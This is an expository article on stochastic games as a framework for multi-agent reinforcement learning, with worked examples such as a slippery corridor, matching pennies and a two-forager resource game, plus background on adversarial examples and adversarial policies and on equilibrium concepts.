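# Stochastic games with a separate reward for each agent, as a framework for competitive and mixed multi-agent reinforcement learning

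## Background: one learning agent, several agents, and adversarial examples

A stochastic game is a mathematical model of several agents acting in a shared, changing environment, each with its own reward function. At every step, each agent chooses an action and receives a reward, and their combined actions determine the probabilities of what happens next. Examples include cars merging into one lane and traders on an exchange. The agents' rewards may agree, conflict, or do some of each, so the model covers teamwork, competition and mixed cases. Stochastic games are a basic framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of how several agents learn by trial and error in each other's presence. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) reports that most studies in this field that use deep neural networks focus on such games.

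A stochastic game with only one agent is a Markov decision process, the usual model of a single learner. If it has only one state and one round of play, it is a matrix game, the basic object of game theory. Research on how trained agents fail also uses the adversarial example, an idea from image recognition.

### One agent: the Markov decision process

A Markov decision process has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function gives the agent a number for each such move. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones, which is called the Markov property. The model also assumes that the environment is stationary, meaning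 that the transition probabilities and reward function stay the same over time.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same state. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds only about 0.35 to the return. Distant rewards count almost in full when γ is near 1 and hardly at all when it is near 0. Because the return depends partly on chance, an agent maximises its expected return. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward.

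*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand, a slippery corridor of three cells. It could be a hallway that a robot vacuum cleaner crosses to reach its charger in the right-hand cell. The robot can try to move left or right. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise its wheels slip and it stays put. The robot earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the charger, which ends the episode, and no reward before that. The discount factor is 0.9.

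From the middle cell, a robot that keeps moving right has an 80% chance of collecting the reward at once and a 20% chance of facing the same situation one step later. The value V of the middle cell therefore satisfies

V(middle) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(middle),

which gives V(middle) = 0.8 / 0.82 ≈ 0.976. The left-hand cell is one successful move further away, and the same reasoning gives it a value of about 0.857. To see that moving right is the better choice, suppose that the robot makes one attempt to go left from the middle cell and heads right ever after. Its expected return is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.857 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.976, or about 0.79, well short of 0.976. The discount factor matters a good deal even in so short a corridor: with γ = 0.5, the left-hand cell would be worth only about 0.40.

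The calculation shows the method that most of the field relies on. The value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so one can work out good behaviour state by state instead of comparing whole plans. The calculation also shows why a single agent never needs to randomise. A policy that mixes two actions earns a weighted average of what each would earn, and an average cannot exceed the larger of the two. Every finite Markov decision process has an optimal deterministic policy, but this is no longer guaranteed when there is a second agent.

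The arithmetic above assumed that the slipping probability was known. Reinforcement learning deals with the case in which it is not. The agent acts, observes the resulting states and rewards, and adjusts its policy to increase the return. Unlike a classifier, which is trained on examples labeled with the right answer, the agent is not told which action was correct. Murphy (2025), in the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning*, describes reinforcement learning as more complicated than training a classifier. The reward may arrive long after the action that led to it, and the agent has to divide its time between actions that have produced high rewards so far and actions that it has hardly tried.

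Some methods estimate the value of each action in each state and then choose the action with the highest estimate. Others adjust the policy's probabilities directly. The estimates for a corridor with three cells fit in a small table, but there are far more possible camera images than any table could hold, so deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. The network generalises from its training situations to similar ones, but its behaviour in dissimilar ones is much harder to predict.

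### Several agents: the matrix game

In a matrix game, each player chooses one action without seeing the others' choices, then receives a payoff that depends on all the choices, and the game ends. With two players, a table can hold all the payoffs.

Matching pennies is the standard small example. Two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails up. The row player wins if the coins match, and the column player wins if they differ. Each cell below lists the row player's payoff first.

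| | Column plays heads | Column plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row plays tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The two payoffs in each cell sum to zero, so whatever one player gains the other loses. In other matrix games the payoffs do not sum to zero, and the players may share an interest in some outcomes but have conflicting interests in others.

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against given strategies of the others. If the column player always plays heads, the row player's best response is heads, which gives a payoff of 1 instead of −1. Finding this best response is an ordinary one-agent problem because the column player's strategy is fixed. But the column player can reason in the same way. If the row player always plays heads, the column player does best to switch to tails. The row player then does best to switch to tails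 too, after which the column player does best to return to heads, and so on through all four cells. In every cell, one player would gain by switching, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

The solution is a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. Suppose the row player shows heads with probability p and the column player with probability q. The row player's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). If p is 0.6, the column player can always show tails, and the row player loses 0.2 per round on average. If p is ½, the expected payoff is zero whatever the column player does. Likewise, if q is ½, it is zero whatever the row player does.

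When both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. A set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others is a Nash equilibrium, and this is the only one in matching pennies. With a second agent, the solution now requires randomness, so a learner that can represent only deterministic policies cannot express it. Garrido-Merchán notes that such a learner will instead cycle through the four cells of the payoff matrix for as long as training lasts.

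John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can randomize their actions. Nash equilibrium has been the default meaning of a "solution" in game theory ever since. However, the theorem gives no practical way to find an equilibrium, and there may be no general method for players who adjust their strategies as they play. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that any adjustment process meeting a minimal set of conditions will fail to converge to the Nash equilibria of some games, so learning agents may not reach an equilibrium even though one exists.

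### How the two models meet

*Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) defined a model that combines the multiple agents of a matrix game with the changing environment of a single-agent Markov decision process. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Stochastic game* describes it, Shapley's version had two players with opposed interests, finitely many states and actions, and a positive chance at every step that play would end. Shapley showed that every such game has a value, an average payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can keep them from exceeding. Both players can achieve this with strategies that depend only on the current state. The chance of ending has the same effect as a discount factor. If play stops with probability 0.1 after each step, a reward one step away is worth 0.9 of a reward now.

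Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, note that a player may have to give up reward now for a better position later, because each choice affects both the immediate reward and the probabilities of the next state. This tradeoff doesn't arise in a matrix game, which has no later states. It does arise in a Markov decision process, but without competing players.

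The model reached machine learning four decades later, in Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994). Littman objected that a Markov decision process treats every other agent as part of the environment, with behaviour that never changes, which is a poor description of an opponent who is also learning. He proposed a model called "Markov games", with any number of agents and a reward function for each, though he worked out only the case of two players with exactly opposed rewards. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019), he recalled that his interest began with a video game called sumo. A good player of sumo needs some random behaviour to wrong-foot the opponent, as in matching pennies, and the standard learning method of the day could not produce it. Littman learned only later that his model was better known as stochastic games,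 a name now used interchangeably with Markov games, and that Shapley's results were older than the Markov decision process, which dates from 1957.

### Adversarial examples

The networks that serve as policies in deep reinforcement learning have a weakness that researchers first described in image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a barely perceptible change to an image can make a network misclassify it. One finds this change by searching for the small alteration that most increases the network's error, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the idea with a picture of a panda, which the network classifies correctly in the original x but incorrectly in the altered version x̃. The distance ‖x − x̃‖ is so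 small that the two pictures look identical to a person.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such small changes matter mainly because neural networks behave in a largely linear way. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, where each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.02, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, each shift raises the sum by only 0.0002, but together they raise it by 2. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out. The more inputs a network has, the more of these small changes an attacker can combine.

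The idea carries over to reinforcement learning with little change. A policy network maps observations to actions, so an attacker who can alter the observations can make the agent act badly. Much of the research on attacking trained agents takes this form. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this research assumes the attacker can access the agent's observation channel, or can at least infer what passes through it.

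An attacker who merely shares a world with the agent usually cannot change the agent's observations arbitrarily. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) gives two examples. Pedestrians and other drivers affect what a self-driving car's camera records, but only in physically possible ways. They cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. A trader can send an exchange orders that will show up in a rival's market data, but cannot rewrite a third party's orders.

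Some attackers can change an agent's observations directly. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares such changes to two familiar kinds of cyberattack. In a man-in-the-middle attack, the intruder reads and alters data on its way to the agent. In sensor spoofing, the intruder feeds false signals to a device such as a GPS receiver, without necessarily seeing the true ones. These attacks require unauthorized access to the agent's equipment or communications, or special apparatus to deceive its sensors, and ordinary participants in traffic or trade have neither.

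Attackers who cannot edit an agent's inputs can still influence it through their own behaviour. Editing an input gives the agent a false picture of an unchanged world, whereas a pedestrian who steps off the kerb changes the world, and the camera records the new scene accurately. An attacker who acts in this way is another agent with its own actions and reward, so a stochastic game can describe the encounter, while a model of edited inputs cannot. Gleave and colleagues use the term "adversarial policy" for a way of acting that makes another agent fail through such changes to the world.

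## Writing a problem down as a stochastic game

A stochastic game has seven parts:

- a set of n agents
- a set S of states
- a set Aᵢ of actions for each agent i
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the environment moves from state s to state s′ when the agents take the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ)
- a reward function Rᵢ(s, a) for each agent i
- a discount factor γ
- an initial distribution, which gives the probability that play starts in each state

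At each step, all the agents see the current state and choose their actions at the same time, without knowing what the others will do. The environment then gives each agent its own reward and moves to the next state. Garrido-Merchán lets the reward depend on the next state as well, while *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (Bowling and Veloso, 2004) uses the shorter form above. Both forms give the same expected returns, because averaging the longer form over the possible next states gives the shorter one.

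A stochastic game differs from a Markov decision process in only two ways. The single action becomes a joint action, with each agent controlling one component, and the single reward becomes a list of rewards, one per agent. Garrido-Merchán attributes everything that is hard about multi-agent reinforcement learning to these two changes.

### A small example

Two foragers share a patch of fruit, which is either full or exhausted. At each step, each forager can wait and gather only what regrows, or take all the fruit it can reach. The patch starts full and stays full only if both wait. Once exhausted, it never recovers and gives no reward. The discount factor is 0.9. Each cell below gives the rewards in a full patch, with forager 1's first.

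| | Forager 2 waits | Forager 2 takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Forager 1 waits** | 2, 2 (patch stays full) | 0, 3 (patch exhausted) |
| **Forager 1 takes** | 3, 0 (patch exhausted) | 1, 1 (patch exhausted) |

Fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems pose the same kind of problem on a larger scale. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, 2017) studies this problem using groups of agents trained with deep reinforcement learning.

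Each agent has its own value function, which gives its expected return from each state:

Vᵢ(s) = E[Rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γRᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ²Rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s]

The expectation depends on the policies of all the agents, not just agent i's. If both foragers always wait, each has a value V = 2 + 0.9V in the full patch, which gives V = 20. Now suppose that forager 1 still always waits, but forager 2 takes with probability 0.1 at each step. Forager 1's value becomes

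V₁ = 0.9 × (2 + 0.9V₁),

or about 9.5. Its policy is the same as before, yet its value has fallen by more than half. Forager 2 also loses by its own occasional greed, though less. Its value is about 11.1, because it collects 3 on the step that ruins the patch. In a Markov decision process one can ask which policy is best, but here the question has an answer only once the other agents' policies are given.

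The discount factor can also change the nature of the problem. If the other forager always waits, waiting is worth 2/(1 − γ) and taking is worth 3. Waiting is better only if γ exceeds 1/3, so two very impatient foragers would have no reason to preserve the patch.

Agents can instead maximise the average reward per step, without discounting. Bowling and Veloso pair this criterion with the assumption that play can get from any state to any other, whatever the agents do. The forager game violates this assumption because nothing leads back from an exhausted patch. The average would also be a poor measure here because it is 2 if both foragers wait forever and 0 if either ever takes, regardless of whether a forager got 3, 1 or nothing on the last good day. Another reason to discount, given by Littman, is that in many undiscounted games it is best to put off risky actions indefinitely.

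### What separate rewards do and do not mean

Bowling and Veloso write that each agent in a stochastic game has "its own independent reward function". "Independent" here means only that each agent has a separate function. Because Rᵢ(s, a) takes the whole joint action as input, one agent's reward can depend heavily on what the others do. For example, forager 1 gets 2 for waiting if forager 2 also waits, but 0 if forager 2 takes. The rewards can also be statistically dependent, as in matching pennies, where one player's payoff determines the other's.

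Some authors use the word more narrowly. In *Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP* (2024), "independent local rewards" depend only on an agent's own state and action. The model adds another reward for every pair of agents within a set distance of each other. Two delivery robots at opposite ends of a warehouse would not affect each other's rewards, but two in the same aisle might.

Agents can affect each other through the transitions even when each agent's reward depends only on its own state and action. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) gives an example with two agents. Agent 2 occupies one of three positions in a row and earns 1 at either end and 0 in the middle. It has only one action, so its rewards depend entirely on agent 1, which pushes it along the row by choosing left or right. Agent 1 earns 0 whatever it chooses. If agent 1 always chooses left,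 agent 2 ends up at the left end and earns 1 at every step from then on. If agent 1 chooses at random, agent 2 spends a third of its time in the middle, where it earns 0.

Players can instead affect each other only through their rewards. In the games of *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026), each player's state depends only on that player's previous state and action. In the forager game, players affect each other through both rewards and states. A forager that takes lowers the other's reward immediately and also destroys the patch on which both depend.

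In *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021), "independent learning" means that agents learn without coordinating with one another, whatever their rewards are.

### Which decision-makers to count as agents

The first modelling choice is which participants to treat as agents. Everything else becomes part of the environment, and the transition and reward functions describe its behaviour. Weather and dice clearly belong in the environment, but other people, animals and programs could be modelled as agents or as part of the environment.

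Leaving a decision-maker off the list is harmless if its policy is fixed. Garrido-Merchán proves that if all the other agents' policies are fixed and depend only on the state, agent i faces an ordinary Markov decision process. One obtains its transition probabilities by averaging over what the others might do:

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here a₋ᵢ is the actions of all agents except i, π₋ᵢ gives their probabilities, and the sum is over all possible combinations of those actions. Standard single-agent methods work on this smaller model, and an optimal policy for it is a best response to the other agents' policies. If forager 2 takes with probability 0.1, forager 1 can treat the patch as one that sometimes fails by itself. Always waiting is worth about 9.5, as before, and taking is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so forager 1 should wait.

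Murphy points out that when another decision-maker changes its behaviour, the transition probabilities one agent faces change too, even though the underlying environment does not. If forager 2 learns to take every time, forager 1 earns 0 by waiting, when it would have earned 1 by taking. The single-agent model did not account for this because it represented forager 2 only as a fixed 10% chance of losing the patch. A decision-maker that can learn, or that stands to gain by changing its behaviour, should therefore usually be on the list of agents.

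Adding agents has drawbacks too. If each agent has five actions, two agents have 25 joint actions and ten agents have nearly ten million. However, *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* warns that the number of joint actions does not always grow with the number of agents. For example, a single controller that sets 1,000 components, each with k options, chooses among k¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Dividing the components equally among ten agents leaves that total unchanged, and each agent chooses among only k¹⁰⁰ combinations.

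Splitting one controller into several agents creates a need to coordinate. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of two agents that score 1 if they choose the same symbol and 0 otherwise. The task is trivial for a single controller. Two agents trained together will also learn to match, but different pairs may settle on different symbols, so agents taken from different training runs may score 0 together even though each run was a complete success. Splitting a controller therefore makes sense only if its parts have to act separately, for instance because they cannot exchange information fast enough.

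Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe how a modeller can represent uncertainty about the environment by adding a fictitious opponent that always works against the learner. The resulting policy is suited to the worst case but somewhat cautious. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a good outcome is worth 10. One action produces it with a probability somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9, and another with a probability of 0.7. The opponent sees the learner's choice and sets the unknown probability to 0.6. The learner therefore compares expected values of 6 and 7 and chooses the second action, even though the first might have been worth 9.

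### What the state must contain

The state must include everything that affects the probabilities of future states and rewards, apart from the agents' own choices. For example, Littman tested his learning method on a simple version of soccer in which two players move on a grid of four rows and five columns, never on the same square, and one of them has the ball. There are 20 × 19 = 380 ways to place the players, and the state must also record who has the ball, which makes 760 states. Without that information, the same step into a goal would sometimes score a point and sometimes not, with nothing in the state to explain the difference. The game carries out the two players' moves in random order, but this order belongs in the transition function because it is drawn anew at each step.

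How much detail to include is partly a matter of judgement, because each further distinction makes the model more realistic but gives the agents more states to learn about. The forager game allows no recovery, so a single mistake ends all future income. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) uses a two-player resource game with three states: rich, poor and collapsed. If both players defect in the rich state, the resource becomes poor, and if both defect again, it collapses. If both cooperate in the poor state, it returns to rich with probability 0.8. Which game is the better model depends on whether the resource can recover, as a fishery might after a bad season and a forest might not.

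The other agents' memory is the part of the state that is easiest to forget. Suppose forager 2 follows a fixed rule: wait on the first two steps and take on the third. If forager 1 can count the steps, its best plan is to wait once and then take, which earns 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7. But if the state records only whether the patch is full, the first three steps all look the same. Always waiting then earns 3.8, and always taking earns 3. The best policy that depends on this state alone is to take with probability about 0.2, which earns about 3.9.

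Forager 2's behaviour is fixed here, so forager 1 has no opponent to outguess. Randomising helps only because the state leaves out a variable. Garrido-Merchán shows that if the other agents' memory is finite, adding it to the state makes the problem a Markov decision process again. If agent i cannot see that memory, it faces a process with a hidden state.

### What each agent can see

In a partially observable stochastic game, the agents do not see the state. The definition adds a set of possible observations for each agent and an observation function Z(o | s′, a), which gives the probability that the agents receive the observations o = (o₁, …, oₙ) after the joint action a leads to the state s′. Agent i sees only oᵢ and its own actions, so it must choose each action based on the history of both. Messages can be modeled within this definition as actions that change what other agents observe.

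Go and backgammon are fully observable, while poker and the video game StarCraft are not (Samvelyan, 2024, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*). Most real problems are also only partially observable. Researchers who study mixed games usually assume partial observation (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023, *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*).

Assuming full observation makes the problem simpler, because an agent that sees the state can ignore everything that came before it. Zhang and colleagues also report relatively little theory for the partially observable case. But the assumption can give agents information they will not have. A robot may be unable to tell two different situations apart, a problem that Bowling and Veloso call state aliasing. It must then either remember enough of the past to distinguish them or act the same way in both, so it may be unable to carry out a policy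 that was optimal with full observation.

A single agent with an incomplete view can work out how likely each hidden state is and treat those probabilities as its state. With several agents this is not enough, because each must also predict what the others will do, and that depends on observations it never received. Garrido-Merchán illustrates the difficulty with two rescuers looking for a victim, who is equally likely to be behind the left or right door. Each rescuer receives a private signal that is correct 80% of the time, then enters a door. They share a score of 10 if both choose the correct door, −10 if both choose the wrong one, and a penalty p if they choose different doors.

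If both follow their signals, both are right 64% of the time, both are wrong 4% of the time, and they split up 32% of the time. Their expected score is 6 + 0.32p, which is 5.36 with a penalty of −2 and −0.4 with a penalty of −20. With the larger penalty, the rescuers do better to ignore their signals and always enter the same door, which averages 0. The signals are equally accurate in both cases, but following them is too risky when the penalty for splitting up is large and neither rescuer knows what the other has seen. A coordinator who saw both signals and sent the rescuers to the same door would average 6 with either penalty. A model that assumed full observation would not capture this effect.

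The agents may also not know one another's reward functions, even though the modeller writes them all down. Zhang and colleagues note that a self-interested agent can rarely see its opponents' policies or rewards, and at best sees samples of their actions.

### Whose reward is whose: team, competitive and mixed games

The last choice is how to assign the rewards, which can reverse the outcome of a game even when everything else stays the same. The table below compares three ways of rewarding the foragers, with their patch and actions unchanged. Each forager receives its own reward, the sum of the two rewards, or its own reward minus the other's.

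| Actions in a full patch | Own reward | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Forager 1 takes, forager 2 waits | 3, 0 | 3, 3 | 3, −3 |
| Forager 1 waits, forager 2 takes | 0, 3 | 3, 3 | −3, 3 |
| Both take | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

If each forager receives the sum, both should always wait. Each then receives a discounted total of 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40, whereas taking yields at most 3 and ends all later rewards. A game in which all agents have the same reward function is called a team game. The agents' interests don't conflict, so one joint policy can be best for all of them, and a single controller choosing every agent's actions could find it by solving a Markov decision process. Giving each forager the average instead of the sum would halve the value to 20 but leave the best policy unchanged. Zhang and colleagues describe a variant in which agents keep their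 own reward functions private but try to maximize the average reward.

If each forager's reward is its own harvest minus the other's, both should take. If the other waits, taking earns 3, while waiting earns nothing now and continues a game whose value to each forager is 0. If the other takes, taking earns 0 and waiting loses 3. Both therefore take, and each has a value of 0. This is a competitive, or zero-sum, game because the rewards always sum to zero. Both foragers would also get 0 if they waited forever, and the patch would survive, but neither has any reason to preserve it because only the difference between their harvests affects their rewards.

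If each forager receives its own reward, the game is mixed, or general-sum, meaning the rewards can relate in any way. The foragers have a strong common interest in waiting together, which is worth 20 to each, while taking from a forager that waits is worth only 3. But a forager that expects the other to take should take too, for a reward of 1 instead of 0, so the game has more than one equilibrium.

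Mixed games range from near-agreement to near-total conflict. Suppose each forager receives its own reward plus w times the other's, so that w = 1 gives the sum of the two rewards and w = −1 gives the difference. If the other forager always waits, waiting is worth 20(1 + w) and taking is worth 3. Waiting is better whenever w is above −0.85, so foragers can put a large negative weight on each other's reward and still have a reason to preserve the patch.

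In larger mixed games it can be hard to say which actions are cooperative. In the forager game a single action is enough to betray the other player, but in a game where agents walk around collecting fruit, no single step is cooperative or selfish by itself. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, argue that cooperation is a property of whole policies, not of single actions. They trained agents on two stochastic games, one about gathering fruit and one about hunting in a pack.

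A game between two opposing teams also counts as mixed in the classification of Zhang and colleagues, because each agent has allies as well as opponents. Samvelyan gives the example of video-game football, where teammates share a reward that is the negative of the other team's. Rewards that sum to zero guarantee completely opposed interests only when there are two agents. With eleven players on each side, rewards of 1 for each player on one team and −1 for each player on the other sum to zero, although every player has ten teammates with the same reward. One can even make any game zero-sum by adding a bystander who has no choices and receives minus the total of everyone else's rewards.

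Designers can often choose between shared and separate rewards. As Du and colleagues explain, a shared reward makes it hard to tell which agent earned it, because an agent that helps and an agent that gets in the way both receive the same number. Individual rewards are easier to learn from, but they create social dilemmas, in which what is best for each agent is bad for the group.

The more serious mistake is to write down a shared reward for agents that do not share one. Suppose that a designer trains two foragers on the sum of their rewards, sees them wait, and concludes that waiting is worth 20 to each. The designer then puts one of them beside a forager that belongs to someone else and has learned to take. The trained forager earns 0, because the shared reward left the conflict over the patch out of the model. The opposite mistake is less dangerous, but two robots with the same owner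 and separate rewards may still strip a patch that the owner would have wanted them to keep.

### One agent or one state

With one agent, the joint action and the list of rewards each have a single entry, so the game is a Markov decision process. If forager 1 has the patch to itself and gets a reward of 2 for waiting and 3 for taking, it should always wait, for a return of 20. It doesn't have to predict what another forager will do.

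With only one state, the agents face the same matrix game at every step. The forager game becomes one if the patch can never run out. Taking is then better whatever the other forager does, since it earns 3 instead of 2 if the other waits and 1 instead of 0 if the other takes. But if both always take, each earns only 10 in total, while each would earn 20 if both always waited. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known matrix game in which individual and common interests conflict. In the original game, the foragers had a reason to wait because taking risked exhausting the patch. Without that risk, taking every time against a forager that always waits earns 30 instead of 3.

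Garrido-Merchán notes that in a one-state game, a policy that depends only on the state cannot react to earlier rounds. A forager that waits if the other waited last round, and takes otherwise, needs a state that records the last joint action. This requires four states, one for each joint action, plus one for the first round. A repeated matrix game therefore becomes a stochastic game with several states once the players can respond to each other's past behaviour.

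## Choosing what counts as a solution

A solution to a Markov decision process is a policy with the highest possible return. A stochastic game usually has no such policy, because each agent's return depends on what the others do. One substitute is the policy that guarantees an agent the highest return whatever the others do. That guaranteed return is the agent's security value. Another substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest. These two ideas lead to the same policies in two-player competitive games but can lead to different ones in mixed games. A mixed game may also have several equilibria that give the same agent very different returns.

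### Two-player competitive games

When two players have exactly opposed rewards, one can calculate the value of each state almost as in a Markov decision process. Let V be a guess at how much each state is worth to player 1. In state s, the players then face a matrix game. If they choose the joint action a, player 1 receives R₁(s, a) + γV(s′), averaged over the possible next states s′, and player 2 receives the negative of that amount. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the highest average payoff that player 1 can guarantee in such a matrix game is also the lowest to which player 2 can hold it. This payoff is the value of the matrix game. The values of the matrix games, one for each state, form a new guess:

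(TV)(s) = max over π₁ of min over π₂ of E[R₁(s, a) + γV(s′)]

Here π₁ and π₂ are the players' action probabilities in state s, and T is Shapley's operator. The calculation is the same as for a single agent, except that the value of a matrix game replaces the maximum over one agent's actions.

Applying T brings any two guesses closer together. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the matrix games built from them differ by at most γd in every entry, because the guess is discounted by γ before it enters each payoff. When no payoff changes by more than γd, a strategy that guaranteed v still guarantees at least v − γd. The value of each game therefore changes by at most γd, and so the two new guesses differ by at most γd. This makes T a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point, and applying T repeatedly converges to it from any starting guess. Reducing the error by a factor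 of a thousand takes 66 rounds with γ = 0.9 and 688 with γ = 0.99.

The fixed point is the value whose existence Shapley proved. Each player can secure it by playing, in each state, an optimal strategy of that state's matrix game. This policy is stationary, meaning it depends only on the current state.

Garrido-Merchán works through a two-state game in which every joint action moves play to the other state and γ is 0.9. State 0 is matching pennies. State 1 has the following payoffs to player 1.

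| | Player 2's first action | Player 2's second action |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1's first action** | 0 | 3 |
| **Player 1's second action** | 2 | −1 |

Matching pennies has a value of 0. In state 1, if player 1 chooses its first action with probability p, it averages 2 − 2p against player 2's first action and 4p − 1 against the second. Both equal 1 when p is ½, and any other p makes one of them smaller, so this matrix game has a value of 1. The players' choices do not affect where play goes next, so the values of the two states satisfy

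V(0) = 0 + 0.9V(1)

V(1) = 1 + 0.9V(0),

which gives V(0) = 0.9/0.19 ≈ 4.737 and V(1) ≈ 5.263. Player 1 guarantees these returns by choosing each action half the time in both states. Player 2 holds it to them by showing heads half the time in state 0 and choosing its first action two-thirds of the time in state 1.

A pair of policies can produce a return very different from the value of the game. Suppose that, in both states, player 1 chooses its first action with probability 0.8 and player 2 chooses its first action with probability 0.25. Player 1's average reward is then −0.3 in state 0 and 1.75 in state 1, and its expected return from state 0 is 6.711. This is well above the game's value of 4.737, which is what player 1 can get against the best opposition, because player 2 is playing badly.

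Player 1's policy is also exploitable. An opponent that always showed tails in state 0 and always chose its first action in state 1 would reduce the policy's return to −1.263. This is exactly 6 less than the return player 1 could have guaranteed, so the policy's exploitability is 6. The score of 6.711 depends on both policies and is weak evidence of how good either one is alone. The same is true of returns measured while agents train against each other.

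In a two-player competitive game, a pair of policies is an equilibrium exactly when each policy secures the highest return its player can guarantee. All equilibria therefore give the same return. Player 1's policy from one equilibrium also forms an equilibrium with player 2's policy from any other, so a designer can prepare one player without knowing which equilibrium policy the opponent will use.

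Competitive games with three or more players lose both properties. They are no easier to solve than mixed games, because adding a third player who takes no actions can turn any two-player mixed game into a competitive one. Garrido-Merchán describes one exception, games in which each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate encounters with individual opponents. Equilibria of these games are again easy to compute.

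### Mixed games have equilibria but no single value

In a mixed game, the other agents pursue their own rewards and may not be trying to reduce anyone else's, so Shapley's operator no longer describes how they will play. Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, proved that an equilibrium in stationary policies still exists in every discounted stochastic game with finitely many players, states and actions. His example was firms competing for a market in which each period's conditions depend on what the firms did in the previous one. Each firm could have its own discount factor.

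The proof has two steps. The first fixes the policies of all agents but one. The remaining agent's problem is then a Markov decision process, so a contraction argument like the one above shows that the agent has a unique best possible return in each state. The second step considers the map from each set of policies to the best responses against it. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, at least one set of policies is among the best responses to itself, which makes it an equilibrium.

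*Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games* (Takahashi, 1964) extended the result to a continuous range of actions, such as all prices between 0 and 100. This version requires the rewards and transition probabilities to vary continuously with the actions. Instead of discounting, Takahashi assumed that play has at least some minimum chance of stopping at every step.

A contraction has only one fixed point, and applying the contraction repeatedly converges to it. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but not that it is unique, and it gives no method for finding one. A game may have many equilibria, and players who repeatedly switch to best responses may never reach any of them, as in matching pennies.

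A policy can depend on the whole history of play, as the course notes for MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) explain. But if the other agents follow their policies from a stationary equilibrium, an agent gains nothing by remembering more than the current state.

### The equilibria of the forager game

The forager game with separate rewards is small enough to solve completely. As before, each forager receives 2 per step while both wait. Rewards end after the first step in which either forager takes. On that step, a forager who takes alone receives 3, and if both take, each receives 1.

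Suppose that forager 2 waits with probability p at every step. For forager 1, taking is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p. Waiting has a value V that satisfies V = p(2 + 0.9V). The two options are equally good when

1.8p² + 0.9p − 1 = 0,

which gives p ≈ 0.536. If p is higher, forager 1 should wait, and if it is lower, forager 1 should take. The game therefore has three stationary equilibria.

| Equilibrium | Each forager's probability of waiting | Return to each |
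|---|---|---|
| Both always wait | 1 | 20 |
| Both randomise | about 0.536 | about 2.07 |
| Both always take | 0 | 1 |

All three returns come from the same state of the same game, so the state has no single value. For the same reason, knowing that two agents have converged to a Nash equilibrium isn't enough to tell how well they are doing.

Each forager's security value is 1. A forager that always takes earns 1 if the other takes and 3 if the other waits, so it is guaranteed at least 1. No policy guarantees more, because a forager earns at most 1 when the other always takes.

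Policies from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium when combined. If forager 1 always waits and forager 2 always takes, each follows a policy from a different equilibrium. But forager 1 earns 0, which is less than its security value, and forager 2 earns only 3. Both would earn more in the "always wait" equilibrium, but forager 1 cannot bring this about on its own.

The set of equilibria also depends on the discount factor γ. When γ is below 1/3, the only stationary equilibrium is for both foragers to take. Waiting together is not an equilibrium because foragers that impatient prefer to take. The equilibrium in which both randomise disappears at γ = 1/3, where the waiting probability it requires reaches 1.

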